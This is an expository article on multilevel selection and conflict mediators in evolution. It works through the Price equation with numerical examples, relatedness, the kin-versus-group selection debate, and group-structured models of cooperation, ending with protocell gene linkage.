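# Formal multilevel models of conflict mediators and fitness decoupling

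## Cooperation and cheating when groups compete

Multilevel selection is natural selection that acts on groups and on their members at the same time. It can occur wherever things that reproduce also live together, such as genes in a genome, cells in an animal, bees in a hive, or bacteria inside an insect. A member gains when its group thrives, but it can also gain by taking more than its share. When many members do this, the group does badly and most of them lose. Biologists have long asked why such groups hold together. Since the 1970s, part of their answer has been traits that keep members from gaining by competing selfishly, such as policing or a fair lottery for reproduction, and they have built mathematical models to work out when these traits spread.

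### A clump of cells

A clump of cells that stay together after dividing can grow and then shed small groups of cells, each of which founds a new clump. Ordinary cells use some of their energy for work that helps the whole clump. In the green algae related to *Volvox*, for instance, they beat their flagella to keep the colony up in the light. A mutant that skips this work can use the energy to divide more. If mutants make up one cell in a hundred in a young clump, and they divide eleven times while the other cells divide ten, they make up about two in a hundred by the time the clump is full-grown. If each new clump starts with the mixture that the old one ended with, mutants are in the majority after seven rounds, and a clump sinks when most of its cells have stopped beating their flagella.

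Biologists call the working cells cooperators, because they give up some of their own reproduction to benefit their group, and the mutants defectors or cheaters, because they take the benefit without contributing. These terms don't imply intention. Fitness is the expected number of offspring, which are new cells for a cell and new clumps for a clump. The mutation gives a cell higher fitness than its neighbours but lowers the fitness of the clump. In *Volvox*, for example, the mutant divides more than the cells that keep it afloat.

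Selection therefore works at two levels. Within-group selection is the change that comes about because members of one clump outreproduce each other, and in every mixed clump it favours the defectors. Between-group selection is the change that comes about because some clumps contribute more than others to the next generation, and it favours clumps with many cooperators. Defectors can gain ground inside every mixed clump and still lose ground in the population as a whole. (The Price equation, an accounting identity, splits the total change into two such parts.)

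Clumps can evolve as clumps only if they differ in output and new clumps resemble the ones they came from. This resemblance is called heritability. A clump that starts out full of cooperators but fills up with defectors as it grows will pass on little of its early advantage. In *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality IV*, Michod, Nedelcu and Roze (2003) summarize Darwin's requirements by saying that a unit of selection must have heritable variation in fitness.

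Most mutations cause no such conflict. In *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, Michod sorts mutations by their effects on the cell and on the group. If a mutation helps both, it sweeps through the population, and if it harms both, it disappears. Conflict comes from mutations that help the cell but harm the group, as in cancer. Michod also assumes that cooperators mutate into defectors and never the reverse, because there are many more ways to break a complicated function than to gain one.

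Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, built something close to this clump in the lab. They used the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, whose threads can fuse on contact, so that nuclei from different spores end up sharing one body. They sowed eight lines of a normal strain so densely that all the spores in each line fused into a single colony. They also grew eight lines of a mutant strain that cannot fuse, so each spore grew into a separate individual. After 31 rounds of harvesting and resowing, spore yield had fallen in all eight fusing lines, about threefold on average, but had not changed significantly in the non-fusing lines. The fusing lines all contained types that made few spores when grown alone, and most of these types outcompeted the ancestor when mixed with it at a ratio of one to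 nine.

The two treatments used different strains, which alone might have explained the result. So the team also tested three of the evolved types against a version of the ancestor that they could not fuse with, and the cheaters' advantage disappeared. The cheaters still did better than their low yields when grown alone would predict, which suggests that fusion is the main way to exploit a neighbour in this fungus, but not the only one. After 41 rounds, seven of the eight lines still contained cooperators as well as cheaters. In one line that the team examined closely, the cheater had an advantage only while it was rare.

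### When a group becomes an individual

An animal is a group of cells that cooperate so closely that people count it as one individual. Biologists call it a transition in individuality when formerly independent units form a group that itself becomes a unit of selection. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) give as examples the union of archaea and bacteria in the first complex cells and the origin of multicellular organisms. They add that not every cooperative group goes on to make such a transition.

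The case for thinking about groups is strongest for the origin of multicellular organisms. In 1996 the geneticist Jerry Coyne told a reporter that he could think of nothing in evolution that required group selection to explain it. Michod replies that all organisms were single cells for billions of years. The success of multicellular organisms seems to make group selection unnecessary, but they are themselves groups that evolved, so we cannot assume they already exist when explaining their origin.

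A group needs some check on its defectors. Michod and colleagues use the term "conflict mediators" for genes that "tweak development" or the organisation of the group and so shift selection towards the group. Their examples for cells include policing, programmed cell death, a lower mutation rate and a life cycle that passes through a small number of cells. The term extends naturally to any heritable trait or rule that reduces what members gain by competing against their own group.

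In the models, a mediator is usually a modifier gene, one that affects selection on another gene without itself coding for cooperation or defection. One example is a gene that sets aside the future egg and sperm cells early in development. This gives defectors fewer cell divisions in which to arise and multiply among those cells, without making any cell more cooperative.

### Relatedness as a slope

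The fungus experiment deliberately varied the relatedness of the nuclei that shared a body. In models of groups, relatedness, written r, is the slope of the regression of a group's average genotype on an individual member's own genotype. If a member's genes make it more cooperative than the population average, r is the fraction of that difference that its group, itself included, is expected to show. In a clone, every member has the same genes, so the group exceeds the average by as much as the member does, and r is 1.

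A member's relatedness to its group, r, includes the member itself, so in a group of n unrelated members r is 1/n. In a group of ten strangers, for example, a member that is more cooperative than the population average raises the group's mean by a tenth of the difference, and the other nine are, on average, no more cooperative than anyone else. For ten full siblings, each related to the others by one half, r is 0.55, which is one tenth for the member itself plus nine tenths of one half.

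Steven Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, explained at length what r means in his models because readers had assumed that random grouping makes it zero. His r measures a member's average relatedness to the whole group, including itself. The symbol is also commonly used for relatedness between two different individuals, which is zero for strangers. Anyone who confuses the two meanings will think that his models work only among kin. But a member of a group of ten gets back a tenth of whatever it does for the group even if it has no relatives there, and that is sometimes enough to favor cooperation.

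In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that helping behaviour spreads when the recipient's fitness gain, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the helper's fitness loss. At first he could describe relatedness only roughly, as a kind of genetic correlation. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, recounts how Hamilton came in 1970 to define it as the regression slope of the recipient's genotype on the helper's. By 1975 Hamilton was insisting that common descent is just one way to get a positive slope. Altruists might also recognise each other, or happen to prefer the same habitat.

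This makes the old dispute between "kin selection" and "group selection" much less contentious. In Frank's view, the rival approaches usually make about the same predictions for the same biological problem, and the argument is over how to divide up the causes. Kin selection applies more widely, since it also covers populations with no clear groups, such as plants that interact with whatever grows nearby. Where groups are as distinct as bodies or hives, describing selection in terms of groups is convenient and loses little.

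### Self-restraint and repression of competition

A defector in a clone takes resources from cells that carry the same genes. A gene that makes a cell take more therefore gains no advantage over its copies in neighbouring cells, and it loses when the group weakens. So relatives may evolve restraint without being forced to, and selection favours more restraint the more closely they are related.

Repressing competition within a group reduces the gain from taking more than one's share. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, starts from the idea that if neighbours could not compete, each could do better only by making the whole group more productive. Brothers who share a pasture, for example, might graze it lightly out of family feeling. Strangers might instead enforce a rule that divides the yield equally, so that a herder gets more only if the pasture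 produces more. This rule requires neither kinship nor a restrained temperament. In Frank's model of policing, low relatedness even makes policing easier to establish, because policing adds little among relatives who already hold back.

In *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) use the distinction between fraternal groups, whose members are relatives of the same kind, and egalitarian groups, whose members are unrelated and may belong to different species. A bacterium inside an insect cell is unrelated to its host, so kin selection cannot make either sacrifice itself for the other. They reviewed cooperation from genomes to human societies and found traits that suppress selfish behaviour at every level.

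In practice, restraint and repression overlap. A life cycle that passes through a single cell is a conflict mediator, but it works through restraint, because it makes all the cells of the next body close relatives.

### From fair meiosis to a general idea

Frank names Adam Smith as a forerunner, though he warns that others would tell this history differently. Smith argued that people with enough common interest in their group would combine to suppress members who act against its welfare. The first clear case in biology was meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm. An animal has two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and each egg or sperm receives one of them. When meiosis is fair, both copies have an equal chance of being passed on, so a gene can leave more copies of itself only if the animal leaves more offspring.

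Some chromosomes bias meiosis in their own favor, which is called meiotic drive, and they often carry harmful genes. The evolutionary biologist Egbert Leigh pointed out that the rest of the genome suffers from this harm and gains by suppressing the cheat. He compared the genome to a "parliament of genes", an image that *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* traces to his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*. In 1977 he wrote of this parliament regulating itself to prevent "cabals of a few" from profiting at the expense of the commonwealth. Leigh also saw that fairness within a group shifts selection up to the level of the group. But this principle attracted little notice because meiosis was the only compelling example anyone knew.

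Richard Alexander, a biologist at the University of Michigan, argued in books of 1979 and 1987 that human societies competed fiercely, and that those with laws and customs limiting reproductive competition among their own members tended to win. His leading example was socially imposed monogamy, which evens out young men's chances of reproducing. Young men are a society's most divisive competitors and also the warriors it depends on. The argument extrapolates a long way from chromosomes, and the comparison alone does not establish it.

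In 1987 Leo Buss applied the same reasoning to the bodies of animals. He argued that cell lineages compete to get into the eggs and sperm, and that separating these reproductive cells from the rest early on stops the competition. A year later John Maynard Smith accepted the logic but doubted that it applied to animal bodies. Most animals begin as a single fertilised egg, so their cells differ only through new mutations, which he thought were too rare to matter and Buss thought were common enough to require control. Maynard Smith held that the cells' near-perfect relatedness already produces restraint, so there is little need for policing.

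*High relatedness is necessary and sufficient* reports an experiment with the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, whose free-living cells gather into a many-celled body. Evolution at low relatedness favoured cheaters that could destroy multicellular development. At high relatedness, mutation and selection within the body were too weak for such cheaters to spread. This supports Maynard Smith's side of the dispute, as does Ågren and colleagues' report that obligate multicellular life has evolved only in lineages whose groups form by clonal growth. But an amoeba's body has roughly 100,000 cells, and larger, longer-lived animals go through far more cell divisions. These animals have many defences against cancer even though they start from one cell. Kinship may get a many-celled body started, and repression may become more important as bodies grow.

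Maynard Smith's more lasting contribution was to generalise the idea to every level. He wrote in 1988 that in each of the major reorganisations of life, individuality at the higher level required suppressing disruptive selection at the lower level.

### What a mediator does, and who pays for it

That statement did not specify a mechanism, but Frank and Michod turned it into explicit models in the 1990s. In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (1995), Frank modeled groups whose members could invest in policing one another. Michod, soon joined by Denis Roze, tracked modifier genes through the growth of cell groups. They called such genes a "necessary prerequisite" for individuality in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of multicellularity* (2001).

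Any model of this kind has to specify how the mediator changes selection, including whose advantage it reduces, by how much, and whether the group benefits as a result. A benefit is not guaranteed. Frank points out that when worker bees eat each other's eggs, they may simply shift reproduction from workers to the queen without making the colony more efficient.

The other question is why any individual would police at all. Policing lowers the fitness of the police, while every cooperator in the group shares the benefit, so a member that cooperates but leaves the policing to others does better than those that police. Sometimes the benefit also arrives late. A host that keeps different strains of its symbionts from mixing may lose fitness at once, but the symbionts become less competitive only after generations of evolution. Alexander wrote that unity "presumably" feeds benefits back to those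 who make and enforce the laws, and a formal model has to specify how. In Frank's model, the police belong to the group they improve, so they recover at least 1/n of the improvement in a group of n members. In Michod's, a modifier gene that protects cooperation tends to sit in the same cells as the gene for cooperating, so it spreads when that gene does.

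## Splitting evolutionary change into within-group and between-group parts

A conflict mediator weakens selection within groups relative to selection between them. A modeller has to measure both kinds of selection in the same units to say by how much. Most biologists do this with the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average into a within-group part and a between-group part. The calculation involves nothing harder than averages, and two small groups are enough to show how it works.

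### Two groups of ten

Suppose a population consists of two groups of ten. One has 8 cooperators and 2 defectors, and the other has 2 cooperators and 8 defectors. Write q for a group's share of cooperators. Everyone in a group benefits from its cooperators, so a defector has 1 + 2q offspring on average. A cooperator gets the same benefit but has 0.4 fewer offspring because of the work it does. Offspring are the same type as their parent.

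In the group with 8 cooperators, each defector has 2.6 offspring and each cooperator 2.2. In the other group, each defector has 1.4 and each cooperator 1.0. Defectors have more offspring in both groups, so the share of cooperators falls from 0.8 to 0.772 in the first and from 0.2 to 0.152 in the second. But in the whole population it rises from 0.500 to 0.544, because most of the next generation comes from the more cooperative group, which has 22.8 offspring to the other's 13.2.

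### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that expresses selection as a covariance, and in 1972 he extended it to groups. A covariance measures how much two quantities vary together and equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

For each of the two groups, let W be its fitness, the average number of offspring per member, and Δq the change in its share of cooperators. For the whole population, let w be the mean fitness and Q the share of cooperators. Applying the equation then takes three steps.

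1. Each group contributes offspring in proportion to W, and a share q + Δq of them are cooperators. The share of cooperators among all offspring, Q + ΔQ, is therefore the average of W(q + Δq) divided by w.
2. Multiplying by w gives w(Q + ΔQ) = average of Wq + average of WΔq.
3. Subtracting wQ from both sides leaves wΔQ on the left. On the right, the average of Wq minus wQ is the covariance of W and q.

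The result is

w ΔQ = Cov(W, q) + average of (W Δq).

In words, mean fitness times the change in the overall frequency of cooperators equals the covariance between a group's fitness and its frequency of cooperators, plus the average across groups of each group's fitness times the change in the frequency of cooperators within it.

In the example, the two groups have fitnesses of 2.28 and 1.32, each 0.48 away from the mean of 1.8. Their shares of cooperators are each 0.3 away from the mean of 0.5. The covariance is 0.48 × 0.3, or 0.144, and dividing it by 1.8 gives a between-group part of +0.080. WΔq is −0.064 in both groups, and dividing it by 1.8 gives a within-group part of −0.036. The total is +0.044, which matches the head count.

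Applying the equation to groups of unequal size only requires weighted averages. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) describes the general form, in which the covariance represents selection and the other term represents transmission, meaning any average difference between parents and their offspring. When the "parents" are groups, selection inside a group appears as imperfect transmission, because the group passes on a different mixture from the one it started with. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) explains that the same equation can split the change inside each group, and so on down to cells or genes. According to Frank, Price described this expansion in 1972, and Hamilton developed it in 1975 into the foundation for later work on group selection.

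### A fine for defectors

Now suppose that a fine reduces every defector's number of offspring by 0.2, and that nobody receives what the defectors lose. The example ignores the fitness lost in imposing the fine.

| | No fine | Fine of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of the group with 8 cooperators | 2.28 | 2.24 |
| Fitness of the group with 2 cooperators | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| Mean fitness | 1.80 | 1.70 |
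| Between-group part | +0.080 | +0.095 |
| Within-group part | −0.036 | −0.019 |
| Total change in the share of cooperators | +0.044 | +0.076 |

The fine halves the defectors' advantage, so the within-group part shrinks. The between-group part grows because the group with 8 defectors loses 0.16 in average fitness and the group with 2 defectors loses only 0.04, which widens the gap between them.

Cooperators leave 19.6 offspring with or without the fine, but the fine reduces the defectors' total from 16.4 to 14.4. The population is therefore less productive at first, and any benefit has to come later, from the higher proportion of cooperators. If the groups continue to differ to the same degree, mean fitness two generations later is 1.96 with the fine and 1.94 without it.

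### How different the groups must be

The covariance combines how much cooperation helps a group with how much the groups differ. Price came to see this as a weakness. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* quotes correspondence from August 1973 in which he told Hamilton that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population.

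If each cooperator is scored as 1 and each defector as 0, the variance of these scores in the whole population is Q(1 − Q), or 0.25 in the example. The variance of the two groups' averages is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. F is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, here 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. The other 0.64 lies within groups.

The between-group gain is the increase in a group's fitness as q goes from 0 to 1. Without the fine it is 1.6, which is the benefit of 2 minus the cost of 0.4. The within-group loss is the amount by which a cooperator falls short of a defector in the same group, 0.4. Before the division by mean fitness, the two parts of the Price equation are then

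- between groups: gain × F × total variance
- within groups: −loss × (1 − F) × total variance.

Cooperation increases when the sum is positive, that is, when

F/(1 − F) > loss/gain.

Without the fine, the right-hand side is 0.4/1.6, or 0.25, so F has to exceed 0.20. With the fine, the loss falls to 0.2 and the gain rises to 1.8, so F only has to exceed 0.10. A population with an F of 0.15 would keep its cooperators only with the fine.

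If the groups are identical, F is zero and there is no between-group part. Cooperation then falls whenever defectors have an advantage inside groups. With five cooperators in each group, their share drops from 0.500 to 0.444 in one generation, or to 0.471 with the fine. A fine this small slows the decline but can't reverse it without differences between groups. A fine of more than 0.4 would make defection a losing strategy even inside a group, so cooperation would rise whatever the value of F.

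Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, derives the same balance in general terms and identifies what can upset it. If space or food limits every group to about the same output, cooperative groups have little advantage to pass on, and the gain approaches zero. If group size has a ceiling and members compete with each other many times for each round of competition between groups, the within-group part dominates. Migration makes groups more alike, which lowers F.

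The two parts can be calculated for a real system. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* deals with an extreme case, cooperators that die helping their group. When every group began with the same proportion of cooperators, the Price equation gave a negative change and they could not persist. Sorting the population into very small groups made most groups all one type, which raised the covariance and reduced the losses within groups. As the mean group size increased, the covariance fell and the losses grew until the two were equal at a mean of about 1.5, which matched both the theory and the experiments. Such a low figure makes sense, because cooperators that die for their group can persist only if nearly all of the benefit goes to their own kind.

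### Why kin selection gives the same answer

F is relatedness to the whole group, the slope r in kin selection theory. In the example, the average cooperator lives in a group where 68 per cent cooperate, itself included, and the average defector lives in one where 32 per cent do, so F is the difference, 0.36.

A kin-selection account starts from the individual, whose fitness is 1, plus 2 times its group's share of cooperators, minus 0.4 if it cooperates. Under Hamilton's rule, cooperation is favored when relatedness (r) times the benefit exceeds the cost, which here means 2r > 0.4, or r > 0.20. With the fine, cooperating reduces fitness by only 0.2 more than defecting does, so the threshold falls to 0.10. Comparing groups gave the same thresholds.

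Gardner explains that the group selection and kin selection accounts must give the same total because both divide the same quantity, the covariance between individual fitness and the individual's trait. Group selection divides it into between-group and within-group parts. Kin selection uses multiple regression to divide it into the effect of an individual's own trait and the effect of its companions' traits. Gardner concludes that decades of argument were "largely over nothing". Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, likewise finds a common set of mathematical components behind four approaches to social evolution.

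*The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* rejects the equivalence, objecting that the method fits straight lines to curved relationships. The two approaches agree easily in the example because each extra cooperator adds the same benefit, so the benefit and cost in Hamilton's rule are fixed numbers.

### Fast deer and slow deer

Hamilton described the two-level equation as a "formal separation of levels of selection". The separation works as arithmetic, but it can mislead about causes. The standard example comes from George Williams, who pointed out in 1966 that a herd of fast deer is just a collection of individually fast deer. If deer form herds by chance, some herds will be faster than others and will do better, even though no deer affects another.

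Suppose that one herd of ten deer has 8 fast members and another herd of ten has 2. A fast deer has 2 young and a slow one has 1, whichever herd it lives in. The share of fast deer across both herds then rises by 0.167 in the next generation. The Price equation assigns 0.107 of this increase to selection within herds and 0.060 to selection between them. More than a third of the change therefore looks like group selection, even though a deer's herd has no effect on how many young it has.

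Michod calls these pseudo-groups because individual differences merely "filter up" to the group. He now thinks that explicit models are needed to identify causes. One remedy, which he developed with Deborah Shelton, compares a member's fitness in the group with its counterfactual fitness, the fitness it would have outside the group. Frank is less concerned. He writes that the mathematics works for any grouping, but most possible groupings have no biological meaning, so the biologist must choose ones that do.

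Contextual analysis, which Heisler and Damuth introduced into evolutionary biology in 1987, handles the deer example better. It measures how an individual's fitness depends on its own trait and, separately, on the make-up of its group. For the deer, the effect of the herd is zero. For the cooperators before the fine, the group's effect contributes +0.100 and the individual's own behaviour −0.056. The Price equation gives the same total, +0.044, but splits it into +0.080 between groups and −0.036 within them. The two splits differ because a group's average fitness includes the fitness its cooperators lose by cooperating.

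Contextual analysis also has an awkward case. Suppose food limits each herd to ten young and fast deer get twice the share of slow ones. A fast deer then raises 1.11 young in the herd with more fast deer and 1.67 in the other, where its rivals are weaker. Contextual analysis finds a herd effect, although both herds produce the same number of young. Gardner objects that the method treats the individual as the thing being selected, and so doesn't capture group selection in the traditional sense. Frank sees it as a way of adding a causal model of fitness to the covariance in the Price equation, not as a rival to that equation. The contextual split seems more informative for deciding whether a mediator works by changing how members affect one another, while the Price split is more informative for deciding whether cooperative groups are outproducing other groups.

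### What an identity can explain

The Price equation holds for any two generations, whatever happened between them. The economist Matthijs van Veelen thinks its users greatly overstate the importance of this. In 2012 he and his colleagues compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Gardner answers that a child learning the game needs to know this. He thinks the equation defines selection and was never meant to predict its course.

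Frank was irritated for another reason. He had himself called the equation a "mathematical tautology" in 1995, and much useful mathematics consists of writing the same thing in a different way. He agrees that a single application of the equation can't predict later generations, since it contains no information about who will reproduce next. But he argues that once a modeller adds the assumptions of an ordinary genetic model, the equation can follow change over time as well as that model can.

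The two groups of ten also illustrate another part of van Veelen's objection. If the benefit depends on the square of q, so that a defector has 1 + 2q² offspring and a cooperator again has 0.4 fewer, then with 8 and 2 cooperators in the groups the between-group gain is still 1.6, the loss is still 0.4, and the F needed is still 0.20. With 4 and 0 cooperators, F is 0.25. The share of cooperators then rises from 0.200 to 0.212 if the benefit is 2q, but falls to 0.170 if it is 2q², because the gain has dropped to 0.4. The equation balances in all four cases, but with the squared benefit, someone who measured the gain in the first population and assumed it was constant would wrongly predict a rise in the second.

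*The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that the equation's generality makes its terms meaningless. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025) proposes a remedy. Van Veelen simulated a population in which fitness depended only on the square of a trait and then fitted a straight line. The slope came out at 0.98, although the true linear effect was zero, and the Price equation still balanced. He shows that each statistical model of fitness has its own Price equation and that all of these equations are identities. Choosing among them takes data and ordinary statistics. One sign of a good choice is that the coefficients stay the same when the make-up of the population changes. The gain of 1.6 does not stay the same when the benefit depends on q².

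In the published peer review, one reviewer pointed out that the "generalized" covariance equation applies to no more situations than the original, and van Veelen agreed that the label was imperfect. The same reviewer thought that most users of the Price equation merely describe a population and don't claim to infer anything from it. Van Veelen replied that description without inference is not serious empirical study. He added that some tests of Hamilton's rule could never have failed, because they defined benefit and cost so that the rule always holds.

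Another reviewer doubted that field biologists could estimate the extra coefficients, since they rarely manage to estimate even the standard ones. This obstacle leaves the practical value of the new equations uncertain. The reviewer still saw a possible step towards reconciliation, because one of the theory's harshest critics was now proposing a version of it. Van Veelen said he also hoped it would help reconcile the two sides.

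The two sides now disagree less about the algebra than about how to use it. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) calls the multilevel version a "tautologically true notational expansion", which is close to what its critics have been saying. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) treats the equation as a form of the product rule, which splits the change in a product into a part due to each factor. It argues that such partitions can also assign causes, and cites work by Otsuka and Okasha that interprets the Price equation in terms of interventions, meaning what would happen if one thing changed and the rest stayed fixed.

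A fast deer that moved to the slower herd would still have 2 young, so the herd doesn't affect how many young it has. But a cooperator that moved from the group with 8 cooperators to one with 2 would drop from about 2.2 offspring to just over 1. We can't see this difference in the two parts of the Price equation, but it follows directly from the rule that sets each member's number of offspring.

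## How the number and size of groups set the threshold for cooperation

The Price equation takes the differences between groups as given. The size of those differences depends on the number of groups, how big they grow and how new ones form. A model that specifies these factors can predict the minimum benefit of cooperation needed for cooperators to spread without policing or any other mediator. A mediator is useful if it lowers that threshold.

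### Groups that grow and split

The best-known threshold comes from Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak's *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006). Their model has a population of m groups, each with at most n members. Members of the same group meet in pairs, and a cooperator gives up a payoff of C to give its partner a benefit of B. The population then changes in small steps.

1. One individual reproduces, and its offspring joins the same group. Individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce.
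2. If the group is now too large, it usually loses one member at random.
3. Occasionally the group splits in two instead, with its members divided at random. Another group, picked at random, then dies out, so that there are still m groups.

No rule rewards cooperative groups directly. Their members reproduce faster, so they overflow more often and therefore split more often.

Traulsen and Nowak assume that selection is weak, meaning that payoffs change reproduction only slightly, and that splitting is rare. They ask how likely it is that the descendants of a single cooperator will take over a population of defectors. A mutant with no effect on fitness would do so with probability 1/(nm), so selection favours cooperation if a cooperator's chance is higher than that. With many groups, the condition is

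B/C > 1 + n/m.

Migration between groups adds another term to the right-hand side.

The condition follows from two takeovers, first of a group and then of the population. Because splits are rare, a cooperator's descendants either take over their own group or disappear before it next splits. Inside the group they are at a disadvantage, since each loses C and helps its rivals but not itself. If they succeed, the population has one group of cooperators among m − 1 groups of defectors. The cooperators then have the advantage, because each receives B − C while the defectors receive nothing.

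Under weak selection, these small effects add up in proportion to the length of each contest. Let s be the proportional increase in reproduction from one unit of payoff. The chance of the first takeover is then 1/n, reduced by a fraction s[(n − 1)C + B]/2. The chance of the second is 1/m, increased by a fraction s(m − 1)(B − C)/2. Cooperation is favoured when the increase outweighs the reduction, that is, when

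(m − 1)(B − C) > (n − 1)C + B.

Rearranging gives B/C > 1 + n/(m − 2), which is close to Traulsen and Nowak's condition when m is large. For example, with ten groups of ten, a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and an s of 1 per cent, the chance of the first takeover is 6 per cent lower than for a neutral mutant, but the chance of the second is 9 per cent higher, so cooperation is favoured.

| Group size n | Number of groups m | Threshold 1 + n/m | Threshold 1 + n/(m − 2) |
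|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 10 | 11 | 13.5 |

The last two populations both contain 1,000 individuals, but the benefit has to be at least ten times as large when the individuals live in ten groups of 100. Cooperators tend to lose the competition within groups, which lasts longer when groups are larger. They tend to win the competition between groups, which lasts longer when there are more groups.

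The condition is equivalent to m/n > C/(B − C). This has the same form as the rule from the Price equation, F/(1 − F) > loss/gain, with m/n in place of F/(1 − F). Ten groups of ten correspond to an F of 0.5, and ten groups of 100 to an F of only 0.09.

The low threshold of 1.1 for cooperation depends on the assumption that groups exchange no members and stay uniform for long periods. Agner Fog (2026), in *Simulation of group selection models*, concludes that in realistic populations of people and most other animals, selection between groups is too weak to make a genetic trait spread when selection between individuals opposes it.

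### A continuum of groups

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, groups nearly always consist of one type. Cooney (2018) studied mixed groups in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* by extending an earlier model by Luo. Individuals reproduce at a rate that depends on their payoff, and each offspring replaces a random member of the same group. Each group also copies itself exactly, at a rate that depends on its members' average payoff, and the copy replaces a random group.

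Cooney then lets the number of groups and their size go to infinity, so that chance no longer matters. A curve f(q) now describes the whole population by showing how common groups with a share q of cooperators are. It changes according to a partial differential equation, or PDE:

∂f/∂t = ∂/∂q [q(1 − q) π(q) f] + λ f [G(q) − average G].

Here π(q) is the payoff advantage of defectors over cooperators in a group with a share q of cooperators, and G(q) is the part of the group's reproduction rate that depends on its make-up. The first term on the right reduces the share of cooperators in every mixed group as long as defectors have an advantage. The second term makes groups that reproduce faster than average more common and slower ones less common. The parameter λ is the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them.

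Cooney and Mori (2022), in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*, proved what happens in the long run if defectors have an advantage in every group but all-cooperator groups reproduce faster than all-defector groups. Cooperation survives if λ exceeds

λ* = θ π(1) / [G(1) − G(0)].

The denominator is the advantage of an all-cooperator group over an all-defector group, and π(1) is a defector's advantage when almost everyone around it cooperates. θ measures how rare nearly all-cooperator groups are at the start. If every mixture is equally common, θ is 1, and one group in a hundred has fewer than 1 per cent defectors. If θ is 2, that share can be one in 10,000.

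The formula comes from comparing the growth rates of nearly pure groups of cooperators and groups of defectors. In a nearly pure group, the share of defectors grows exponentially at rate π(1). A group that is still nearly pure after a long time must therefore have started with very few defectors, and the fraction of groups that started with few enough shrinks at rate θπ(1) as that time increases. Competition between groups multiplies the nearly pure groups at rate λG(1) and the all-defector groups at rate λG(0). Cooperation survives if λG(1) − θπ(1) is greater than λG(0), which is equivalent to λ > λ*.

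The number and size of groups do not appear in this threshold because both are infinite, but the threshold depends heavily on the starting population. If no group starts close to pure cooperation, θ is infinite and no amount of competition between groups can preserve cooperation. If some groups start with no defectors, θ is zero and any competition between groups is enough to preserve it, because the model has no mutation or migration and exact copies of a pure group stay pure. A steady supply of mutant defectors, like the one Michod assumes, would remove this guarantee.

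### The shadow of lower-level selection

Above the threshold, the population settles into a stable range of mixtures of cooperators and defectors. The average group reproduction rate is then G(1) − θπ(1)/λ. It rises as competition between groups gets stronger, but it can never exceed G(1), the rate of an all-cooperator group. This limit matters only when a group reproduces fastest with a few defectors, because the population then never reaches the best mixture, however strong the competition between groups. Cooney calls this effect the shadow of lower-level selection.

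In one of Cooney and Mori's examples, G is 2 for an all-defector group and 2.5 for an all-cooperator group, and it peaks at about 2.56 when 75 per cent of the group cooperates. When θ is 3, λ* is 12, and the average G is 2.25 at a λ of 24 and 2.45 at a λ of 120. As λ grows without limit, the average approaches 2.5, which is only slightly below the peak, but nearly all groups end up with about 50 per cent cooperators, far from the 75 per cent that maximises G.

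The reason is that the share of cooperators within a group never rises. A group with the best mixture will eventually have too many defectors, and so will its copies. Only groups that start with almost all cooperators can keep producing new groups with the best mixture, so G(1) sets the limit on long-run growth. As these groups slowly fill with defectors, they at first reproduce faster than average, and their numbers grow. Once they fall below 50 per cent cooperators, they reproduce more slowly than average, and their numbers shrink. Most groups therefore have close to 50 per cent cooperators.

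### Linking genes on a chromosome

The shadow is darkest when a group needs both types equally. Cooney, Rossine and colleagues (2021), in *A PDE Model for Protocell Evolution and the Origin of Chromosomes*, studied this case in protocells, the simple membrane-bound bags of genes that may have preceded true cells. Each gene in a protocell copies itself separately. A "fast" gene has a copying advantage s over a "slow" gene, but the slow gene helps the protocell to reproduce. If q is the share of slow genes, the protocell's reproduction rate, above a fixed baseline, is

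G(q) = q(1 − ηq).

The number η measures how much the protocell needs both genes. When η is 0, the protocell does best with only slow genes, and when η is 1, it does best with equal numbers of both. Cooney and Mori's formulas give the following results.

| Need for both genes, η | Best share of slow genes | Share under unlimited group competition | Threshold λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | θs |
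| 0.75 | 67% | 33% | 4θs |
| 0.9 | 56% | 11% | 10θs |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | none |

In the last row, a protocell with only slow genes reproduces no faster than one with only fast genes. The denominator of λ* is therefore zero, and the slow gene dies out however small the fast gene's advantage is, even though protocells need both genes equally.

Cooney and colleagues then added a third type of replicator, a fast gene and a slow gene joined together like a short chromosome. Neither gene in the pair can copy itself without the other, so they no longer compete. A protocell containing only pairs keeps equal numbers of the two genes as the pairs copy themselves, which is the best mixture when it needs both equally. Unlinked fast genes can still outgrow the pairs, so competition between protocells has to be strong enough to limit the fast genes. The team showed mathematically that linkage can let the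 two genes coexist when pairs compete with fast genes, and found coexistence in simulations with all three types.

Linkage is a conflict mediator because it reduces how much the fast gene can gain by harming the protocell. It lets a protocell with the best mixture of genes produce others like itself, without making any gene more cooperative or strengthening competition between protocells.

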